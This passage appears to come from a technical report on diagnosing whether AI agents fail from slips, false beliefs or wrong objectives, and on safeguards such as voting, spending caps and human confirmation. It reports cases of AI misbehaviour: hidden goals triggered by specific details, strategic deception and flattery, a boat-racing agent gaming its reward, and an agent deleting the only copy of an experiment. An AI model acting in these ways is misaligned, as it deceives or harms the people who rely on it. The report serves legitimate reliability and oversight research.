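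Rerunning a scenario can mislead because some software always selects the model's most likely output, so a borderline error can recur exactly and look like a policy. Too few runs can also miss a rare error. An agent that fails 5% of the time will complete 30 runs without a failure about one time in five.

Squared error offers a way to measure how repeatable a failure is, because it splits exactly into two parts:

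error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the agent's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. If the right price is 100 and the agent's prices average 106 with a standard deviation of 8, the squared bias is 36 and the variance is 64. The mean squared error is their sum, 100, so variance accounts for 64% of it.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, from January 2026, reports this variance share for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and other versions gave similar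 results.

On every task, variance made up more of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning might just mean the question was hard, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in answers with more reasoning than the median than in shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered that share, except for Sonnet 4.

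In the Qwen3 family, the variance share fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that minimises a function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

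### What a variance share can't show

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the study's measure is only a ratio, so a model that hardly ever errs can still score as highly incoherent. For example, if an agent fails a pass-or-fail task with probability p and a failure counts as 1, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance share is therefore 1 − p, so an agent that fails 1% of the time scores 99%, whatever causes the failures. An analyst should look at the failure rate in each situation as well as the share.

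RobertM also thinks the results on model size lean against the paper's emphasis. In another family, Gemma 3, the variance share fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied in the comments that two of three settings show a robust rise. One is a survey of people's impressions of how intelligent and coherent various animals, people, organisations and AI models are, and the other is the experiment with small trained models. The evidence from language models in ordinary use is mixed. In their summary of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the researchers now call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

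Even that finding has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The spread would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation is weaker for the software repairs, which had no list of answers to choose from, but nobody has ruled it out.

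The study's main limit for separating execution from objectives is that it contained few wrong objectives. The researchers divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the trainers wanted, and they believe the second was negligible in their tasks. So most of the bias they measured probably came from questions the models couldn't answer, and RobertM is right that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a contrary aim. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a hidden goal would also show up as bias, because the AI system would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That holds if the system pursues the goal in every run. But if it does so only when a particular detail of the situation is present, and the analyst lets that detail vary, its behaviour counts as variance.

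### Raising the cost of an error

An analyst can also increase the principal's loss from the failure and see whether the failure becomes rarer. Suppose an agent takes the worse of two actions 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. If its errors follow the logit formula, doubling the loss squares those odds to 1 to 81, and the failure rate falls to about 1.2%. Such a fall suggests that the agent cares about the principal's loss and was choosing carelessly.

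If the failure rate stays the same when the stakes change, the result is harder to interpret. A pure slip would produce this result, but so would an objective that leaves out the loss or an agent that doesn't believe the loss will occur. The replay test helps distinguish these explanations. A failure that happens in 5% of replays regardless of the stakes looks like a slip, while one that happens in 97% of them looks like a policy or a fixed fault.

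If the analyst adds the sentence "each late delivery costs the firm $10,000", the agent may improve because the sentence fills a gap in its instructions. The original failure would then have come from a misspecified objective, even though the improvement makes it look like carelessness. It is safer to mention a cost from the start and change only the number.

### Comparing the plan with the action

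When an agent writes down its reasoning, an analyst can check whether its action matches the decision it wrote down. This works best on tasks where the right answer can be computed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* uses a game in which the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. A standard rule is to score each button by its average reward so far, add a bonus if the player has rarely pressed it, and press the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model, to write out this rule, compute the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 presses each.

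The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The tests covered only small and mid-sized Gemma2 models, so the size of this gap may not carry over to current agents.

A mismatch like this means the failure came after the written calculation, but it doesn't prove an execution error. Random slips would be spread across the buttons, whereas most of these presses went to a familiar one. The model behaved as if it also aimed to collect rewards it already knew about. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether this was a habit from training or a real preference.

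Some mismatches arise outside the model. In the same paper's training set-up, a short program searches the model's answer for its chosen action and substitutes a random one if it finds nothing valid. An analyst who compares the notes only with the final record would blame the model for the program's substitution, so the raw output is worth checking first.

A match between plan and action can also mislead if the written reasons aren't the real ones. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the models' stated estimates were less accurate than estimates read from their internal states in four of five comparisons. A firm that relied on the agent's words could conclude that the agent had a false belief when the model held better information that it didn't report.

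### Supplying the missing step

A stronger test is to give the agent the result of one step and check whether the failure persists. If the agent receives a finished decision and only has to carry it out, any remaining failure is in execution. If it receives the facts and the failure disappears, the problem was in its beliefs or its search for information.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports that when the models were made to try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to the performance of the standard rule. It could evidently use the information once it had it, so much of its usual shortfall came from failing to explore.

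In the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, supplying the belief did not help in the same way. Putting the estimate of the opponent from a model's internal state into its prompt changed the model's actions considerably but didn't reliably raise its payoffs. For Llama 3.1 70B, a best response to the internal estimate would have captured 96% of the possible improvement over the model's own play, which got only about a third of the way from random to optimal. When the researchers pushed the internal states directly towards a different estimate, the models' play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A better forecast of the opponent would therefore do little to improve these models' results.

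*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a blog post, proposes a sequence of tests for diagnosing the failures of agents on long tasks. The analyst first repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision. If that fixes the failure, the agent had lost track of the instruction. The analyst then offers the agent a way to request more information. If the agent asks and then acts well, it had been failing to look for information it needed. The post attributes any remaining failures to a gap in the agent's values. It predicts that lost instructions account for most failures, but offers no measurements.

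The tests are useful, but a failure that persists after a repeated instruction doesn't necessarily come from the objective. A form that saves the wrong number, for example, will keep doing so however often the analyst repeats the instruction. Repetition can also alter the objective as well as remind the agent of it, because it can change how much weight the agent gives that instruction relative to others. To show that the objective is at fault, the analyst should change it and check whether the failure changes too.

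### Estimating the noise around a target

With continuous actions, such as a throw or a bid, an analyst often sees where the action landed but not where the agent aimed. The skill estimators for darts and billiards that Nieves-Rivera and Archibald review are meant to estimate both how accurately an agent executes its actions and how well it chooses its targets. In darts, a tight cluster in a poor part of the board suggests accurate throwing at a badly chosen target, while a wide scatter around a good part suggests inaccurate throwing at a well-chosen one.

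The estimators differ in what they assume about the choice of target. The oldest compares the player's average score with what perfectly rational players of various skill levels would earn. It therefore blames the hand for everything, and a steady player who aims badly gets a low rating for execution. A later method assumes that players either aim at one of a few sensible targets or choose at random, which means that someone has to list the sensible targets first. The method called JEEDS drops this requirement and estimates the quality of the choice and the spread of the throw together. As in the earlier model of an agent that chooses from a menu, it multiplies the probability of each choice by the probability that this choice turns into the observed action, and adds up the results:

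P(x | σ, λ) = Σ P(t | σ, λ) × f(x | t, σ), where the sum runs over all possible targets t.

Here x is the executed action, σ is the spread of the execution error, and λ is the precision in the logit formula. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald's estimator keeps many guesses about σ and λ. After each throw, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that throw was likely. It also shifts the guesses slightly, so that the estimate can change as a player tires.

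To use any of these methods, the analyst needs to know the payoff of every action. The methods separate execution from choice only for the objective that the analyst supplies. A darts player who secretly earns a bonus for hitting the left side of the board would look like a poor decision-maker.

In the earlier example, the battery agent's output varied with a standard deviation of 2, and its best target was about 105. Suppose a log of deliveries averages 100 with the same spread. The analyst can conclude that the noise is modest and the aim is wrong, but cannot tell from the log why the aim is wrong. The agent might believe that its output is exact, or its instructions might penalise surplus power.

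### How games mislead the tests

In many games, the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Suppose a buyer's agent can audit a supplier's invoices. The supplier gains 1 from an overcharge that nobody notices and loses 9 if an audit reveals it. The supplier has no expected gain from overcharging if the agent audits at least 10% of invoices, and in equilibrium the agent audits exactly 10%, at random. If an analyst replays one invoice 30 times, the agent will audit it about three times. The agent has made no error, even though its choices look like noise.

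The test should compare how often an agent takes an action with how often it intends to. In 1,000 replays, an agent that intends to audit 10% of the time should produce about 100 audits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of only 60 would indicate a problem, because it is more than four standard deviations below 100.

Testing an agent by raising the cost of an error can also mislead. The 10% audit rate depends only on the supplier's payoffs, because it is set so that the supplier gains nothing by overcharging. If the buyer's loss from an overcharge doubles, the equilibrium audit rate stays at 10% and the supplier overcharges less often. An analyst who expects a careful agent to audit more when its principal has more to lose would wrongly conclude that this agent ignores the principal's losses.

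Deliberate randomness also makes a wrong objective harder to detect. Suppose the buyer has ten equally large suppliers, and the agent never audits one of them but audits the others 11% of the time. The overall rate is still about 10%. Sorting the audits by supplier exposes the pattern quickly, since an agent that audited every supplier at a 10% rate would leave 100 invoices from one supplier unaudited only about three times in 100,000. Knowing what to sort by is difficult, because the wrong objective might affect the agent's behavior only near a deadline, or only with a counterpart that makes threats.

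Live opponents adjust as they try to infer the agent's intentions, so by the tenth run the agent no longer faces the same situation as in the first. For the replay test, the analyst should fix the other side's messages in advance.

### False beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent can fail consistently even though its objective is right and its execution flawless, because it misunderstands how the world works. Experience would normally correct such a mistake, but *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which it doesn't. The paper uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. The agent can represent only a limited set of models of the world, none of them true. It adopts the model that best fits the data it has seen and takes the action that is best under that model. An action is an equilibrium if the data it generates lead the agent to adopt a model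 under which that action is best.

Suppose an agent assumes that suppliers always open 10 above their costs. In fact, their costs are 95, and they open at 120 with buyers who give in easily and at 105 with buyers who hold firm. An agent that gives in easily sees opening offers of 120, infers costs of 110 and pays 115. If it held firm, it would see offers of 105, correctly infer costs of 95 and insist on about 98. In both cases, what the agent observes is consistent with its assumption and supports the way it bargains.

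The agent that pays 115 looks just like one with a misspecified objective. It fails in every replay, its notes match its actions, and a larger penalty for overpaying wouldn't help, because by its own estimate it already pays close to the minimum. One test is to make the agent hold firm until the suppliers adjust, and then let it choose again. If it keeps holding firm, a mistaken belief caused the failure. If it goes back to paying 115 even though suppliers now open at 105, its objective is something other than a low price.

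Xu and colleagues argue that language models' flattery, fabrication and strategic deception can arise in this way, as sensible responses to a flawed view of the world rather than as errors. In experiments with six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, they found that behaviour switched abruptly between safe and unsafe as they varied the rewards. If this is typical, an analyst learns very little from raising the penalty slightly and seeing no effect.

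Their broader claim deserves some caution because a theorist with enough freedom to choose an agent's beliefs can make almost any behaviour look rational, much as Armstrong and Mindermann can fit behaviour to any objective. Xu and colleagues limit that freedom by requiring the agent's beliefs to fit its experience as closely as its limited models allow. This makes the explanation testable, but an analyst still has to change the beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too.

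### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a firm's agent negotiates the price of components. The firm instructs it to pay at most 100 per unit unless the firm would otherwise run out of parts, and to close every negotiation it begins. The firm also tells it that each breach of the limit costs the firm $1,000. The agent signed 30 of 200 contracts at prices above 100, although the firm was never short of parts.

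The analyst replays each of the 200 negotiations 30 times from just before the final decision, with the supplier's messages fixed. In 20 negotiations, the agent signs above the limit in 97% of runs. In the other 180, it does so in 5%. Ten of those 180 had gone wrong originally, about the number expected from a 5% error rate, and in the replays these ten fail no more often than the rest. Calculated negotiation by negotiation, the variance share is about 32%. Treating all 200 contracts as one situation gives a failure rate of 15% and a variance share of 85%, which would suggest an agent with the right goal and unreliable execution.

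Next, the analyst reads the agent's notes. In 255 of the 270 failed runs from the 180 ordinary negotiations, the agent settles on a price of 100 or less in its notes, but the signed form shows the supplier's opening quote. The form loads that quote by default, and the agent sometimes fails to overwrite it. In the 20 consistent failures, the price in the notes matches the price on the form. In eight of these, the agent mentions a shortage of parts, based on an outdated stock table. In the other twelve, the supplier had threatened to walk away, and the agent cites its instruction to close every negotiation.

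The notes might be rationalisations, so the analyst changes one thing at a time. The table shows how often the agent signs above the limit after each change.

| Change | 180 ordinary negotiations | 8 that mention a shortage | 12 with a threat to walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 97% | 97% |
| Stated cost of a breach raised to $10,000 | 5% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct stock figures supplied | 5% | 5% | 97% |
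| Instruction to close every negotiation deleted | 5% | 97% | 5% |
| Final price supplied, agent only fills in the form | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The higher cost changes almost nothing, so on its own it would have left the cause open. Giving the agent correct stock figures eliminates only the eight breaches that mention a shortage, so a false belief caused those. Deleting the instruction eliminates only the twelve that followed a threat, which suggests a misspecified objective that affects behavior only when a supplier is about to leave. The 5% breach rate remains when the agent has nothing to decide, so it comes from execution. Of the original 30 breaches, about 12 came from the objective, 8 from a false belief and 10 from execution.

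Every slip favoured the supplier, so the agent might sometimes be leaving the high quote in place on purpose. To test this, the analyst changes the default to 50, well below any agreed price. About 5% of the signed forms now show 50, whereas an agent that wanted to favour suppliers would have corrected a default that hurts them. The agent's goal could still be to accept whatever default the form contains one time in twenty, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no record of its behaviour could rule this out. But the firm can reasonably assume that its agent has no such goal and remove the default.

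## Reducing execution error

The firm in the worked diagnosis could prevent its agent's slips by changing one field on a form. Slips often have no single cause like this, and in those cases a designer has to lower the overall error rate or limit the damage errors do.

### Why small error rates matter

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. Solving for n gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability s:

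n = ln(s) / ln(p).

A system with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore make achievable tasks ten times longer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* but note that it assumes constant accuracy and an agent that never corrects itself. Real agents break both assumptions, with opposite effects on the chance of success. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

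The steps may also differ in difficulty. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) models a task as a few key steps with a high error rate and many safe ones. If a negotiation of 100 steps has five key steps with a 5% error rate each, and the rest almost never fail, the agent completes it about 77% of the time. In this model, a longer task is much riskier only if it has more key steps, and the designer can concentrate safeguards on those steps.

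### Measuring execution on its own

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues ruled out bad plans by supplying the plan themselves. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Their notion of execution is wider than the one in this report, which counts a wrong sum as a bad choice in the five-link chain from wish to effect.

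All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and a larger share of wrong answers lowered it more. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, lost little accuracy from length alone but still made more errors when their earlier answers contained errors.

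Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The researchers suggest that training for success on whole tasks may make the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models work more independently because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context.

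Reasoning also helped when the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could add no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

Other remedies were less useful. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Showing them only the latest turns worked well, but this suits tasks like keeping a running total, where the last total contains everything the model needs. It would cause problems in a negotiation, where the model needs to remember its earlier offers.

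### How newer models do

More recent tests still find that earlier mistakes lead to further ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance dropped by 10–42% after models saw one mistake earlier in the conversation and by 24–62% after five. More than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated an earlier mistake.

Long tasks also remained difficult for the models of early 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137–163 minutes. These failures included misread screens and poor plans as well as slips.

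METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that the length of the tasks AI models complete unaided kept growing exponentially through 2025. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months. The two studies measured different things, and both findings could be true because, by the formula above, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

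More reasoning does not always reduce execution error. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested models that control actions directly, including some from the GPT-6 generation, and found that they carried out actions better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one.

### Trying several times and voting

An agent can work out the same step several times and take the answer that most of the tries agree on. Suppose each of three tries is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, and wrong tries all give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two tries are:

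3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The benefit is larger when the original error rate is low.

| Error rate of one try | Error rate of three votes | 100 steps, one try each | 100 steps, three votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | almost never succeed | 6% succeed |
| 1% | 0.03% | 37% succeed | 97% succeed |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 90% succeed | 99.97% succeed |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed this method much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate call for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no longer history. The system kept asking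 until one answer was k votes ahead. If a single try is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Voting requires each try to be right more than half the time and errors to be mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because confused answers tended to be wrong in the same places. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also has a known strategy and one correct move at each point, which few negotiations have.

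Sinha and colleagues got only a marginal improvement from voting on the running total. Their tries probably shared the errors already in the conversation, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started each try afresh. A fresh start also helped small code-writing models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), where it worked at least as well as asking the model to reflect on its failed attempt and used far fewer words.

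Voting cannot remove a bias that the voters share, however many votes are taken. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. These errors were mostly false beliefs, but slips can coincide too. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out a calculation of 196 dependent steps. Voting could remove the arithmetic slips, but the more common failure was losing track of the calculation's state, and several failed runs contained the same skip from step 40 to step 48.

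Majority voting can even raise the error rate. Suppose three agents each err on 10% of cases, and whenever one errs, exactly one other errs with it. The majority is then wrong on 15% of cases. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general limit on a majority's error rate as twice the average voter's.

An alternative to counting votes is to have a second model pick the best of several complete attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in agents' runs and used it to make this choice. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. The method needs several complete attempts, and a live counterpart usually allows only one.

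### Running the strategy as code

A language model can also write its strategy as a program before play begins. The program then makes the moves, so the model cannot choose one action and write down another during play.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of illegal moves, which caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. It tested a partial and a full version of its method. In the partial version, the model wrote a program that checked each proposed move and prompted the model for another if it was illegal. After a few rounds of correction, the program eliminated illegal moves in tests of 145 games. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games and lost 38%.

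In the full version, a program played 16 one-player games alone. Its average score was 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, but GPT-5.2 scored higher than the program in five games and lower in three.

Both versions have limits. The check stops only illegal moves, so it would miss a mistaken order for 400 units instead of 40. Lou and colleagues did not try the full version in two-player games because a program that plays them well has to anticipate the opponent. A program also repeats any bug in every match, which turns an occasional execution error into a configuration error, but the firm can find the bug by testing because it recurs.

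### Hard limits

A hard limit, such as a spending cap, blocks an action whatever the agent's reasons for it. The purchasing agent intends to order 40 perishable units but mistakenly orders 30 in 5% of cases and 400 in another 5%, which cuts the principal's average payoff from 10 to 4.9. If the ordering system rejects any order above 100 units and sends it back to the agent, the error rate falls only from 10% to about 5%, but the average payoff rises to 9.9. This is because the remaining errors are orders for 30 units, which reduce the payoff only slightly.

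The software around a model should enforce limits such as step budgets, rather than relying on the model to keep to them. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested whether models could keep to a step budget and other constraints over 8–12 actions, and GPT-5 passed 10% of these tasks. *StateM* (2026), a system for running agents on computer tasks, applies the same principle more widely. It separates inspection from action, so an agent cannot change anything while inspecting files, and it sends important arithmetic to an exact calculator.

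Hard limits also block good actions. If the principal needs 400 units one day in a hundred, somebody has to be able to lift the cap. A cap on each order doesn't prevent ten mistaken orders for 40 units each, so the system also needs a limit on the total.

### Training with disturbed actions

For robots and other machines with continuous actions, a designer can disturb the agent's actions during training so that it learns to leave a margin. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, add a disturbance of limited size to each action. As in the worst-case error model, they assume that it is always the most harmful one. Their method trains the agent on a weighted average of two estimates:

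ω × (value without disturbance) + (1 − ω) × (value under the worst disturbance).

A lower weight ω makes the agent more cautious. When a change would improve one value but reduce the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version, which considers only the worst disturbance, converges to the best possible policy. In simulated control tasks, the practical versions withstood several kinds of disturbance better while keeping their ordinary performance.

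In the example of the battery that earns 120 for delivering at least 100 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, such an agent learns to aim above 100. If its output can be off by up to 2, aiming for 100 earns 20 when nothing goes wrong but loses 98 when it falls short by 2. Aiming for 102 earns 18 when nothing goes wrong and never less than 16. The training doesn't make the battery more accurate, and the margin is too small if the real errors exceed 2. Such a margin is also a poor fit for text, where the typical slip is an extra zero.

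### Asking a person first

An agent can ask a person before taking a step it cannot undo. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) analyze when this is worthwhile in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. ("Corrigibility" means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.) In their model, a defending agent faces an adversary, as in network security. The agent can make one of two moves itself or ask a person to choose. The person knows the payoffs, sees the adversary's move and picks the better reply with probability p.

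If the person is always right, the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt about which move is better. If the person chooses at random (p = 1/2), asking is never better than acting alone. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how sure the agent is. If both wrong moves would be equally bad, the agent should ask only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. For example, an agent that is 95% sure should not consult a person who errs 10% of the time.

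When a step is irreversible, taking it wrongly usually does more harm than wrongly holding back, which makes it more attractive to ask a person first. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a payment is correct. Sending a wrong payment loses 100, and holding back a correct one loses 5. On average, sending it loses 5, holding it back loses 4.75, and following the advice of a person who errs 10% of the time loses about 1. If the delay and the person's time add another 3 to the loss, asking is still the best option, but only if the person errs less than 18% of the time.

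This calculation applies to an agent that has doubts, but an agent about to make a slip has none, because it has made the right decision and the mistake happens when it carries that decision out. The system should therefore require confirmation for certain actions, such as any payment above a set amount, whether or not the agent is unsure. The person confirming also needs to see the order that will be sent, because the agent's summary would describe the order it intended.

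A checker does not need to be as good at the task as the agent. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent learns when to ask and an overseer learns when to step in. In a simulated grid with lava, the overseer knew nothing about the goal and picked random moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, and the pair reached the goal without a violation. The method also reduced safety violations in simulated office and household tasks, although a language model played the human there. Danger was easy to recognise in the grid, but it can be harder to recognise elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Every step looked reasonable, and a hurried checker might have approved the deletion.

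### What is different in games

In most of these tests, the agent can discard a bad attempt and start again. In a game, the other side may already have accepted a mistaken offer or learned something from it. Voting and checking therefore have to happen before the agent submits an action. After that, the agent has to rely on the other side's forgiveness or disclose the error and make amends.

The agent may also get less help noticing its mistakes in a strategic interaction. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered because error messages alerted them to mistakes they had missed, but a supplier that profits from a mistaken order for 400 units has no reason to point out the error.

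Checks take time, which rivals can use to act first. Suppose a deal is worth 10, and a rival has a 2% chance of taking it in each minute of delay. A ten-minute check loses the deal 18% of the time, which reduces its average value to 8.2. If the agent errs 5% of the time without the check and each error loses 30, skipping the check yields an average of 8.5, which is better than checking. If each error loses 50, that average falls to 7.5, and checking is better.

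Some safeguards against error also interfere with deliberate randomness. The buyer's agent audits 10% of invoices at random because a lower rate would make overcharging profitable. If a designer has the agent decide by majority vote over three tries, it audits an invoice only when at least two tries favour it. The audit rate then falls to 2.8%, and the supplier can overcharge at a profit. The agent should settle the probability first, with a vote if necessary, and then use a program to make a single random draw.

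A rival that knows the safeguards can plan around them. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, a dishonest supplier will send invoices for $9,900. If the approver goes home at six, the supplier will make urgent demands at seven. Dable-Heath and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the adversary doesn't know a person is advising the defender. Checking a random share of the smaller payments makes the rule harder to exploit. With the payoffs in the audit example, checking slightly more than 10% of them would be enough.

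## Setting the objective of an agent that will meet other agents

Safeguards against execution error bring an agent's actions closer to what it intends. How much this helps the principal depends on the agent's objective, and a principal that writes down an objective nearly always leaves something out. In games, even a principal that could write down exactly what it wants may do better by giving its agent a different objective.

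### Why objectives come out incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective of an AI system to a contract. In one of its examples, a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every possible situation, and economists accepted decades ago that people can rarely write one.

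Most of the reasons carry over to AI. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they think of takes time and money. A reward can't include things that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn, just as a contract can't depend on things a court can't verify. Some gaps are deliberate, because people who expect to know more later prefer to settle the details then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They cite a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

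Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, so a buyer can refuse rotten peas even if the contract never mentions rot. An AI agent can fill gaps this way only if it has learned the same conventions. Language models have learned many of them from text, which probably makes them safer than the boat, but they are unlikely to have learned a firm's own unwritten priorities.

### How bad an incomplete objective can get

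*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm that can result when an agent's objective omits things the principal values. The principal values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent keeps improving only the attributes in its objective. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. As the system optimizes these two, the total value to the designer rises at first, then levels off and finally drops below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

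The same can happen with a purchasing agent. Suppose its objective includes only the discount, and the supplier funds a discount of x per unit by cutting quality that is worth x²/10 to the firm. The firm's real gain is then x − x²/10.

| Discount per unit | Value of lost quality | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 40 | 160 | −120 |

Each row is better than the one above it by the agent's objective, but this firm is better off with an agent that can't negotiate more than 5 off the price than with one that gets 20 off.

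Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that unlimited optimisation of an incomplete objective can make the principal's payoff arbitrarily low under two conditions. One is that a sufficiently extreme value of any attribute is either infeasible or bad for the principal. Formally, for every payoff level u, the set of feasible outcomes worth at least u to the principal must be closed and bounded. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, as when each extra dollar of discount lowers quality more than the last.

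The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the firm can send back any part that has lost more than 10 in quality, the agent has to stop at a discount of 10, and the firm ends up with 0 instead of −120. A limit of 2.5 would produce the best row of the table, but a firm that knew enough to set that limit would probably have included quality in the objective.

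The proof starts with the outcome that scores highest on the agent's objective among all those worth at least u to the principal. The agent can beat that score by giving up a little more of an omitted attribute, and any outcome that beats it must be worth less than u. This holds however the agent searches, so a better algorithm doesn't protect the principal. The proof does assume that the agent continues without limit, and many real tasks end long before that. The theorem is a reason to watch an agent that keeps getting better at its stated goal, but it doesn't predict how much the principal will lose under a particular contract.

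### Revising the objective along the way

A principal could forbid the agent from changing anything that its objective omits. In the model, every gain on the objective would then be a real gain. The purchasing agent, for example, could accept only discounts that don't reduce quality. But the firm would have to enforce this rule for many things it hasn't thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a principal that checks the results at regular intervals and then gives the agent a new objective or switches it off. Checking alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the agent sacrifices a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and gives up omitted attributes only to get more of the listed ones. Under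 this assumption, the principal should list the attributes that currently bring it the most value for the resources they use. Small improvements in these attributes raise the principal's payoff, and the principal rewrites the list when the priorities shift.

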